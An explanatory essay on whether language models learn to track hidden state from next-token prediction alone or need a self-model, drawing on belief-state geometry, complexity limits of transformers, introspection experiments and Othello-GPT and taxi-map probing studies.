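# Whether a learned system can track facts through training alone or needs self-awareness

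## What it means to track facts, and what counts as self-awareness

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, explain that following a text involves keeping an up-to-date record of where things are and how they have changed, including changes the text doesn't state. In their example, a box holds only a key, and a character takes the key out. Readers can infer that the box is now empty, though no sentence says so.

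Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often answer a question about the box correctly. Their makers wrote no rules about boxes into them, but trained them to predict text and then to be useful in conversation. It is an open question how much a system can learn from such training, and whether a system that tracks facts must also represent itself. The dispute has no single founding text and is spread across machine learning papers, psychology, philosophy and forum threads.

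### Four tasks in one example

The *state* of a story, game or task is the set of facts that hold at a given point in it. *State tracking* means giving answers that stay correct as events change the state. The empty box is an example. Someone may have invented the story a minute ago, so a system can't answer from memory of earlier reading.

Recalling a stored fact is different from following a passage. To answer "What is the capital of France?" from recall, a model has to use what it learned in training. The two tasks can conflict. If a passage claims that the capital of France is Rome, a model that follows the passage will answer Rome, while one that relies on recall will answer Paris. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an experiment built on this conflict.

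Now suppose we learn from the story only that someone took the key away, and a system is asked where the key is. A guess such as "in her pocket" might be right, but the answer isn't in the story. The system has to recognize that the answer is missing, and then say so or look further.

The last job is to track where each claim came from. Twenty turns into a conversation, the record may include the claim "the box is empty", which the user may have stated or the model may have inferred. The difference matters when new evidence contradicts the claim, because a shaky inference deserves less trust than a report from someone who looked. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) warns that a conversational system that cannot separate its own output from the user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts that the user supplied.

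A system that does one of these jobs well may not be able to do the others. A chess program, for example, keeps perfect track of the board but has no record of where any claim came from.

### How the training works, and how researchers look inside

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten of them, with the animal coming out as "ech", "id" and "na". Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Next-token training* adjusts the model so that it assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next in its training text. The quantity that training reduces is the *loss*:

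−Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The loss on a passage is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token. A token given probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

That formula has no term for boxes or keys. If a training story continues "She looked into the box again and found it empty", the loss falls when the model gives more probability to "empty". Any pressure to get the state right comes through predictions like that one.

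Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second module, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, reworks the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to what was already there. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer ℓ computes

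h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)), then h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′).

These intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model computes new activations for every text. So the model has to store the capital of France in its weights, and it can represent that a particular invented box is empty only in its activations.

A researcher can test this by running the model on many stories, saving the activations at the last token, labeling each story "empty" or "not empty", and training a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain the information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, stress that little else follows. Later layers may never use the information. A powerful probe may work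 out the answer from unrelated signals, so careful researchers also train a probe on random labels and report the gap between the two accuracies. A probe that fails may be too weak to detect information that is present.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses information held in its activations. A researcher takes two stories that differ only in whether the key leaves the box, runs the model on the story where the key stays, and saves some of its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the story where the key leaves, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "empty" to "a key", the output depends on information in the replaced activations. A null result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, networks often hold the same information in several places, and another pathway can compensate for the one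 the researcher disturbed.

### Four grades of self-awareness

"Self-awareness" is defined much more loosely than "state tracking". In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on models that monitor and regulate their own processing and found no agreed definition of metacognition; some authors use the word for little more than revising a draft answer. The experiments mostly measure four abilities, which require increasingly direct access to the system's own workings.

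*Source separation* means treating what the system produced itself differently from what it received from outside. Animals do this with their own movements. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) summarises comparator accounts, in which an animal uses a copy of its motor command to predict what its senses should register, and a mismatch helps to mark an event as coming from elsewhere. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) describes a framework in which people judge where a memory came from by its perceptual detail, its setting, its emotional tone and traces of the mental work behind it. A language model may be able to separate sources more easily, because its input contains the conversation, usually with labels for who wrote what.

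Ranjan and colleagues tested six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on pairs of words. The model copied the second word from the prompt on some trials and made one up on others. When asked immediately where the second word came from, the models identified their own words every time, but those words were still in view. When asked after a block of pairs, they were right on average about 48% of their own words and 66% of the supplied words, where guessing would give 50%. The perfect score on the immediate question is therefore weak evidence of anything like a self.

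*Knowledge monitoring* means registering whether one knows an answer and acting on that, two steps that Liu and colleagues call monitoring and control. A model can monitor well without using any information specific to itself, because some questions are hard for everyone. *Self-Awareness*, a forum post drafted at OpenAI in July 2022, proposes a test for this in which an imaginary model, BigBot, forecasts which questions it will get right and which ones a similar model, OmegaStar, will get right. If BigBot forecasts its own results better than it forecasts OmegaStar's, and better than OmegaStar forecasts BigBot's, general difficulty is a poor explanation. The post adds that a real experiment of this kind, found later, showed the advantage in only one of two models, a result that seemed so implausible that it cast doubt on the method.

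*Self-prediction* means answering correctly about one's own behaviour, by whatever route. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a school arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. After a misleading addition to the prompt, GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked separately whether the addition would change the answer, both models said it would not. A correct reply could have come from inner access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave, and the test does not distinguish between these.

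The stricter term *introspection* means reporting an internal state through a causal link to that state, not by inference from one's outputs or general knowledge. People know they are hungry without watching themselves eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain this *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, sets four conditions for counting a model's report about its own internal state as introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so a model that calls itself a transformer only because training taught it the phrase does not qualify. The state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also register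 the state before putting it into words. If an experimenter stimulates a network until it is bound to produce the word "love", the sentence "I am thinking about love" does not show that the model registered the state first.

Lindsey then added activation patterns for particular concepts to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models have a simpler ability to react to anything unusual. They had no access to the Claude models, but in four open-weight models they added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept, and the models often reported an injection there too. They also object that no level of accuracy would be enough, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some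 internal number passes a threshold could detect tampering reliably, through a direct causal link, without representing its own state in any interesting sense. Lindsey grants that his experiments offer only indirect evidence that the models meet the condition of registering a state before reporting it.

These grades do not build on one another in a fixed order. The *Self-Awareness* post imagines OracleBot, which predicts its own inner workings better than those of other models but never connects facts about "OracleBot" with what it should itself do. The post also imagines HelperBot, which makes that connection but cannot introspect at all.

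Whether a system has conscious experience is a separate question, because the tests above would give the same results either way. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats awareness as a functional capacity that tests can measure and leaves consciousness aside as unresolved. Lindsey also makes no claim about subjective experience.

### Three positions, and what would count against them

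Williamson argues that fact-tracking emerges from prediction, using the example of a page from an algebraic geometry textbook with one symbol hidden. A mathematician can see that the symbol names a point, but can't tell which point from the paragraph alone. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain. Williamson concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding.

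A system can predict accurately without understanding, if understanding means having a particular kind of inner structure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, observe that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without containing a model of the game. A *world model* is internal structure that represents the state and how it changes, and that the system uses to produce its outputs. Li and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, which requires a representation of the state but not of its changes. They call such a model *emergent* when no equally simple function could read the state off the network's output. This condition excludes cases where the task itself required the state as an answer, and it makes claims of emergence testable for individual networks.

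Another position is that engineers can train the capacity on purpose by scoring a model on it. Zeng and colleagues trained models in self-prediction with reinforcement learning (training that strengthens outputs that score well), and performance rose in three families of models. They do not think the gains consistently amount to introspection.

The remaining position is that a system needs a *self-model*, meaning any internal representation of its own knowledge, outputs, behaviour or internal states. Some philosophers go further and hold that thought about an objective world requires self-consciousness. A plainer, practical version is that a system that acts will sometimes move the key itself, and it then has to count its own action among the events.

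These positions overlap because a system could learn a self-model through training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that introspective abilities emerge from standard training without explicit supervision. Singh and colleagues consider the current evidence for introspection in the strong sense insufficient. Even if they are right, a system could acquire the ability to track facts by learning to predict, and that ability could rely partly on even a limited learned self-model.

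The claim that training is enough is about how a system gets the ability to track facts, while the claim that a self-model is necessary is about what the finished system contains, so different observations are relevant to each.

The claim that training suffices would be weaker if systems kept failing on questions whose answers are in the text, even as models, data and training grew, but stopped failing once engineers added a part that training did not produce, such as a hand-built log of the system's own statements. A single model's failure is weak evidence. Earlier tests with objects in boxes had suggested that tracking took billions of parameters, but Drożdż and Heilbron later found human-level tracking at 410 million.

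A system that tracks state well without a self-model would be evidence against the claim that tracking facts requires self-awareness. So would a system that keeps tracking state after researchers disable its representations of itself. Both are hard to establish, because weak probes may miss a self-model and backup pathways may take over from the disabled representations. If tracking collapsed along with the self-model, that would show only that the network tested relies on its self-model, not that every system that tracks facts needs one.

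Whether a system needs a self-model to monitor its own knowledge depends partly on how "self-model" is defined. Any system that registers whether it knows an answer has an internal signal that varies with its knowledge. If that signal counts as a representation of the system's own knowledge, then knowledge monitoring requires a self-model by definition. Under the stricter standard of Singh and colleagues, a signal can vary with a state without being about it, so the question remains open. In the cases of the empty box and the capital of France, the definition doesn't settle whether a self-model contributes anything, and experiments are needed to find out. Remembering where a claim came from is an intermediate case, because labels in a transcript may be enough while the system can still read the transcript.

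## Why predicting text can require tracking hidden state

The argument from Williamson's missing symbol in the geometry textbook applies whenever something the reader can't see affects which words come next. It also applies to the box with the key, because the words of the story depend on where the key is, the key moves as the story goes on, and the reader has only the words.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this kind of setting as a pair of probability rules. Zhu's version also includes the actions of an agent. For a reader who only watches, the rules reduce to

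sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ) and oₜ ~ p(· | sₜ).

Here sₜ is the hidden state at time t. It determines the probabilities of the next state and of the observation oₜ, which for a language model is a token. A process like this is called a *hidden Markov model*. The state can include anything that affects later tokens, such as where the key is or what ending the author has in mind.

### The belief update

Someone who knew the current state could ignore the past completely, because past tokens would carry no further information about future ones. A predictor usually can't be certain of the state, so the best it can do is average over the possibilities:

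p(oₜ | past) = Σₛ p(oₜ | s) b(s)

The number b(s) is the probability of state s given everything observed so far, and the distribution b is the *belief state*. A predictor with b and the two rules could predict just as well without keeping the text.

If two different pasts call for different predictions and a predictor treats them alike, it must give wrong probabilities after at least one of them. The average of −log p reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so this predictor's loss is higher than the minimum. The same holds for a difference that matters only ten tokens later, because the loss counts those tokens too. The best possible predictor therefore has to track whatever information about the hidden state helps predict future tokens. It doesn't have to store a list of probabilities, as long as its predictions are the same as if it did.

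Updating the belief takes two steps. Bayes' rule brings in the new observation o, and then the transition step allows for the state having changed:

b̂(s) = p(o | s) b(s) / Σᵣ p(o | r) b(r)

b′(s′) = Σₛ p(s′ | s) b̂(s)

In a small example, an object starts in box A or box B with equal probability and switches boxes with probability 0.1 per step. At each step someone reports which box it is in, and each report is right with probability 0.8.

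| Event | Calculation | Probability of box A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 |
| Report "A" | 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) | 0.8 |
| Possible switch | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Report "B" | 0.2 × 0.74 / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26) | about 0.42 |

If the object never moved, the two reports would cancel and leave 0.5. Because it may have moved since the older report, the newer one counts for more. The reports "B" and then "A" would give about 0.58, so the order matters, and a predictor that kept only a tally of the reports could not account for it.

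However, the tally would predict almost as well. After "A" and then "B", allowing for one more possible switch, the next report is "A" with probability 0.46, while the tally would give 0.5. That error adds about 0.003 to the average loss on a token where even the best predictor has a loss of about 0.69. Training therefore favours tracking the object properly, but the signal is weak and competes with everything else in the text that a model could learn to predict better.

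### Belief states inside trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers learn anything like this. They generated the training data from hidden Markov models of their own, so they could calculate the correct belief after every sequence and compare it with the network's activations. They write the whole update as one formula:

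η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The row of probabilities η is the belief. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of producing token x while moving from one particular hidden state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. In the two-box example, the matrix for the report "A" has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18), and the update changes the belief from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.74, 0.26) in one step.

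The first process Shai and colleagues studied, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. They trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually over training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

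The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks because, in Mess3, beliefs that lie far apart also lead to very different next-token predictions, which the network has to compute anyway. A better test would use different beliefs that lead to the same next-token predictions.

In a process that endlessly repeats "0, 1, random bit", two readers can hold different beliefs about the hidden state but make the same prediction about the next token. A reader who has just seen "01" knows that the random bit comes next. A reader who has just seen "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the fixed 0 that follows it. Both should give even odds on the next token, but only the first knows that the token after that will be 0.

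The paper's second experiment used a process in which many distinct beliefs give the same next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits and then a bit that depends on whether they differ, and it has 36 distinct belief states. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between the correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that didn't affect the next token, even though it was trained only on next-token prediction. Training can favour such distinctions when they help with later tokens, because the loss covers every token in the passage and attention lets later predictions draw on earlier activations. The regression recovered these beliefs only when it had the activations of all layers together. The last layer alone wasn't enough, as one would expect if it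 only produces the next prediction.

Like any probe, the regression shows only that the information is present. The processes are also tiny compared with English, for which nobody can write down the hidden states.

A full belief about a world grows exponentially with the number of objects in it. For N objects with three possible states each, it needs 3ᴺ − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs about each object need only 2N. But separate beliefs can lose information. Suppose a story establishes that the key and the coin are in different boxes, but not which is in which. Separate beliefs give each object even odds of being in either box, but don't record that the two are apart.

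*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers learn one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. The 2024 experiments and a 2025 follow-up by Riechers and colleagues had trained networks on small processes one at a time and found a fractal arrangement for each. The 2026 experiments ran five such processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token, one of 432. Nothing in the tokens marked which part came from which process. A full joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would vary in 10 in total. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Larger networks gave similar results, even though they had ample room for the joint belief.

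When the parts did depend on one another, the networks still began with a separate belief about each part, as in the key-and-coin example. These separate beliefs took fewer dimensions to represent but were slightly inaccurate. The networks added dimensions only gradually during training.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies to the predictor with the lowest possible loss, and no language model is that predictor. Nor does the argument show that gradient descent will move toward it by tracking state better and better. A network can reduce its loss a great deal with tallies and other rough rules before the remaining 0.003 matters, and some networks trained on games and maps predict well without learning a coherent model of the board or the streets.

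Even the ideal predictor needs to track only the distinctions that affect the text. If no sentence ever depends on the colour of the box's lining, the predictor gains nothing by tracking it. Similarly, Zhu's definition of world models does not require them to capture every aspect of an environment.

The hidden state belongs to whatever produces the text, including the people who write it. If nearly everyone who writes about a subject repeats the same mistake, the best predictor will repeat it too. Representing the truth as well improves its predictions only if the truth affects what people write. In the two-box example, the reports were right 80% of the time, so tracking the object's real position helped predict them. If the reporter had been guessing, a perfect predictor could have ignored the object because its position would not have affected the reports.

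The argument also doesn't establish when the tracking has to happen. A system that reads word by word and doesn't store the text must update its belief as it reads, or it loses the information. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could wait until someone asks about the key and work out the answer then.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained language models on stories that describe the contents of seven boxes, then put objects in, take them out or move them, and end with a question about one box. At the last token before the answer in CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). Both accuracy figures leave out objects that the story never mentions.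 The probes also could not find earlier states of the queried box in earlier layers, where they should appear if the model were working through the changes one at a time. The model seemed to gather the relevant facts in parallel once it reached the question.

This doesn't contradict the experiments on belief geometry. An up-to-date belief was useful at every position in those experiments because nearly every token depended on the hidden state, whereas most words in a story about boxes don't depend on what is in box 4.

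### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Even if training always found the best weights, a transformer would still have a fixed number of layers, whether it reads a two-line story or a novel. The belief update as written above needs one step per observation, each starting from the result of the last. For a long enough text, a transformer can't carry out those steps in order within a single pass, so it needs a shortcut.

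Some hidden state is easy to track. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of a light switch that someone flips repeatedly. To know whether the light is on, it's enough to know whether the number of flips is odd or even. Their hard example is a list of instructions to swap numbered balls two at a time, say the first with the third and then the third with the fifth, followed by the question of where ball 5 ends up. Counting the swaps isn't enough, because the same swaps in a different order can put the ball somewhere else. The general task of working out the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements is called *permutation composition*.

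Complexity theory makes the difference precise by classifying problems by the circuits that can solve them. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, calls TC⁰ the usual rough theoretical model for neural networks. The class NC¹ allows each gate only a limited number of inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, but whether the reverse holds is unknown.

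In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is *NC¹-complete*, which means that any problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. A constant-depth circuit that tracked five balls through any number of swaps would therefore make TC⁰ and NC¹ equal. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier shown that transformers fall within TC⁰ if the precision of their numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-ball problem for inputs of every length. Merrill and colleagues showed that the same problem can be encoded in a less artificial form, as a list of chess moves that gives only the starting and target squares of each move.

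The 2024 paper extended the result to *state-space models*, a rival design that seemed better suited to the job because each layer keeps a running memory:

hᵢ = Aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ xᵢ

The new memory hᵢ combines the old memory, multiplied by a matrix A, with the new input xᵢ. In the common versions, A either doesn't depend on the input or is diagonal, so that it only rescales each entry separately. In both cases a constant-depth circuit can compute the whole chain of updates at once, so the memory doesn't add the required computational power. Consistent with the theory, transformers and two state-space designs with a fixed number of layers failed to learn permutation composition in experiments, while an older type of recurrent network learned it with a single layer. A state-space model did too after Merrill and colleagues let the input determine the full matrix.

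The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, and the depth a network needs grows slowly with input length. Because composing permutations is associative, a network can compute a₀a₁a₂a₃ as (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃), working out both brackets at the same time. If each layer doubles the number of swaps covered, ten layers can handle 1,024 swaps and thirty layers can handle more than a billion. In principle, then, a current language model has plenty of depth for any story about five balls of realistic length. Experiments are needed to find out whether it learns to use that depth.

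Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on permutation composition and worked out which algorithms they had learned. In one test, they changed the start of a sequence and patched in the original activations up to a given position in a given layer. If a network works by doubling, the stretch that must be patched to restore the original answer should get exponentially longer in deeper layers. Some models used doubling. The others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used a version of doubling to choose among the rest.

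The networks that relied on the odd-even shortcut often did worse on long sequences. Which method a network learned depended largely on chance, but Li, Guo and Andreas could steer it toward either method with an intermediate training task. They found no evidence that any model simulated the swaps one after another. A network that works by doubling may never represent where the balls were halfway through. Its intermediate layers hold the combined effect of stretches of swaps, such as "whatever was first is now third".

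These experiments show that gradient descent can find an efficient algorithm for a hard tracking problem, though it sometimes finds a more brittle one. They don't show that state tracking emerges from ordinary text, because the training target was the correct arrangement itself.

### The unproved assumption

The theoretical limit depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which Merrill and colleagues describe as a widely held conjecture. That kind of support now deserves some caution. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. He lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result.

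The assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹ still stands but remains unproved. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls proving strong lower bounds against TC⁰ circuits a central open problem. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026), dated 10 November, after the refutation, lists the relationship between the two classes as open. Proofs that VP and VNP differ appeared two weeks later. That question is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP and concerns circuits that add and multiply. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

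If someone proved that TC⁰ equals NC¹, a constant-depth circuit for the five-ball problem would exist, and the theoretical case against transformers would lose its main support. The proof would not change the results of experiments in which transformers failed to learn the task.

### Written steps, and where the predictor comes in

The limit applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes down intermediate results gets another pass for every token it writes. If it writes out the order of the five balls after each swap, it only ever has to apply one swap to a list it can see, so a longer problem requires more writing but not more layers. Tang and colleagues, summarizing several earlier papers, say that written reasoning eases the constraint on layers by moving computation into the length of the text.

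*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reports that a network built only from gated attention can't solve even the light-switch problem unless its written working grows polynomially with the length of the input. This result assumes that the network's numbers have constant precision, a stricter assumption than the one behind the TC⁰ result.

When a model writes out its steps, it also reads text that it produced itself, so its own mistakes can become part of the evidence. In the belief update, someone else produced every observation. The update used a prior belief about the object, a rule for how the object moves and a rule for how reports depend on the object's location. None of these refers to the predictor, so any two predictors that started from the same assumptions and heard the same reports should arrive at 0.42. Zhu's full version covers systems that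 act, and it includes the agent's own actions among the things that change the state.

The figure of 0.42 would count as a self-model on the loosest definition, since it changes with what the predictor has heard. But the update uses it only as a probability about the object. The predictor never has to represent the belief as its own or compare it with anyone else's.

The update does require a model of the reporter. The figure of 0.8 describes how reliable that person is, and to predict real text well, a system would need to know much more, such as what the speaker saw and whether they have a reason to lie. Representing what other people know and don't know therefore helps a system predict what they write, but this is different from representing its own knowledge and ignorance.

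## What game, map and orbit experiments show about learned world models

Real networks predict imperfectly, so only experiments can show which hidden state they track. Board games, street maps and planetary orbits suit these experiments because a researcher can write down the correct state at every step and compare it with what the network represents or does.

### Othello from a list of moves

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares by two players, one with black discs and one with white. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and the players take turns adding one. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs in several directions, so the legal moves depend on colours all over the board.

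Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc. The network received no rules, colours or picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4. Its 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

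There are far too many possible Othello games for the network to memorise, but Li and colleagues also checked whether it was relying on memory. They chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves, removed every training game that began with it, and trained the network again. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the network still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

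They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer. Probes with their own hidden layer did much better, misclassifying only 1.7% in the seventh layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25%, so the probes were not simply working out the board from the moves.

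To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a position, chose one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different disc there:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, p(x) is the probe's output for x, B′ is the board with one square changed, L measures the mismatch between p(x) and B′, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Then they let the network finish its prediction and compared the result with the legal moves on the new board. If there were nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

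If the network made no use of what the probe had found, the edit would have left its predictions unchanged, with an average of 2.68 errors. After the edit, the average was 0.12. The edits also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so it must have a fairly general way of working out the legal moves from a represented board.

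### "Mine" and "yours"

The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The earlier score was close to the 76% or so that a probe would get by identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc, since about 53% of squares are empty in an average position.

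"Mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's, so a probe must combine it with whose turn it is to get the colour. A linear probe adds up separate pieces of evidence and can't reverse the meaning of one piece depending on another. The probes with a hidden layer could do this, which is why they succeeded with black and white.

With the right coding, Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's internal board by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer. Changing the owner of a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found attention heads that attended only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

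"Mine" refers to a role in the game, the player to move. There is some reason to think it also shows the network representing itself, because the next token is the network's own output and "mine" picks out the discs that match the one it is about to place. But the input contains only squares, not who chose them. The activations would therefore be the same whether the network had chosen every move, had played only Black, or was processing a game between two strangers, and in each case "mine" would switch sides after every move.

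Coding the board this way lets the network use one procedure to find legal moves for both colours, because the rules are the same for both players. If the network played only Black, a representation of its own side would have to refer to Black throughout the game, and this network has no information that would let it do that. If "mine" counted as a self-model because it helps determine the network's output, every represented square on the board would count as one too.

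### A board or a collection of rules

The original Othello-GPT result came from one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models (GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5) to predict Othello moves and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. The models reached up to 99% accuracy in what the paper calls unsupervised grounding, and they learned very similar board features. The original result was therefore probably not a quirk of one architecture, though these figures don't show whether the models use the board layout to choose moves.

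Chess gives similar evidence. Toshniwal and colleagues had already trained a language model on chess games and found that it predicted legal moves accurately and seemed to track the board. Li and colleagues note that this study did not examine the model's internal representations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Karvonen that examined the internal representations of chess-playing language models.

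The main objection is that a network could get the board right by using many local rules that tend to work, such as the hypothetical rule "if the last move was A4, then B4 has probably changed hands". Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2024 forum post by jylin04 and colleagues that describes Othello-GPT's computations as a "bag of heuristics" and not a coherent world model.

The editing experiments don't rule this out, because they test how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, not how it gets from the list of moves to the board. A patchwork of rules could handle that earlier step. However, the correct way to update an Othello board is itself a set of local rules, one for each line through the new disc. A network made of local rules could still have a world model if the rules feed a shared record of the board, the network chooses its moves from that record, and the rules stay correct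 in unusual games.

Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network uses both an internal board and shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. But editing the internal board still changed the late-game predictions as it should, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the shortcut had not replaced the board.

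### Taxi routes and incoherent maps

A high rate of legal predictions can be weak evidence that a system tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

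Their alternative uses a result from the theory of formal languages, the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Let L(q) be the set of all legal continuations from state q. In a system with no redundant states,

q₁ ≠ q₂ implies L(q₁) ≠ L(q₂).

So two different states always differ in some legal continuation, though that continuation may be many steps long. This gives two tests. The **compression** test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The **distinction** test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%.

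Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi trips in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

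They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, the one trained on random games and one that Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games. The first two Othello columns in the table come from the original experiments.

| Training data | Legal next step | State read by probe | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
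| Taxi, varied shortest routes | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 95% | 91% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

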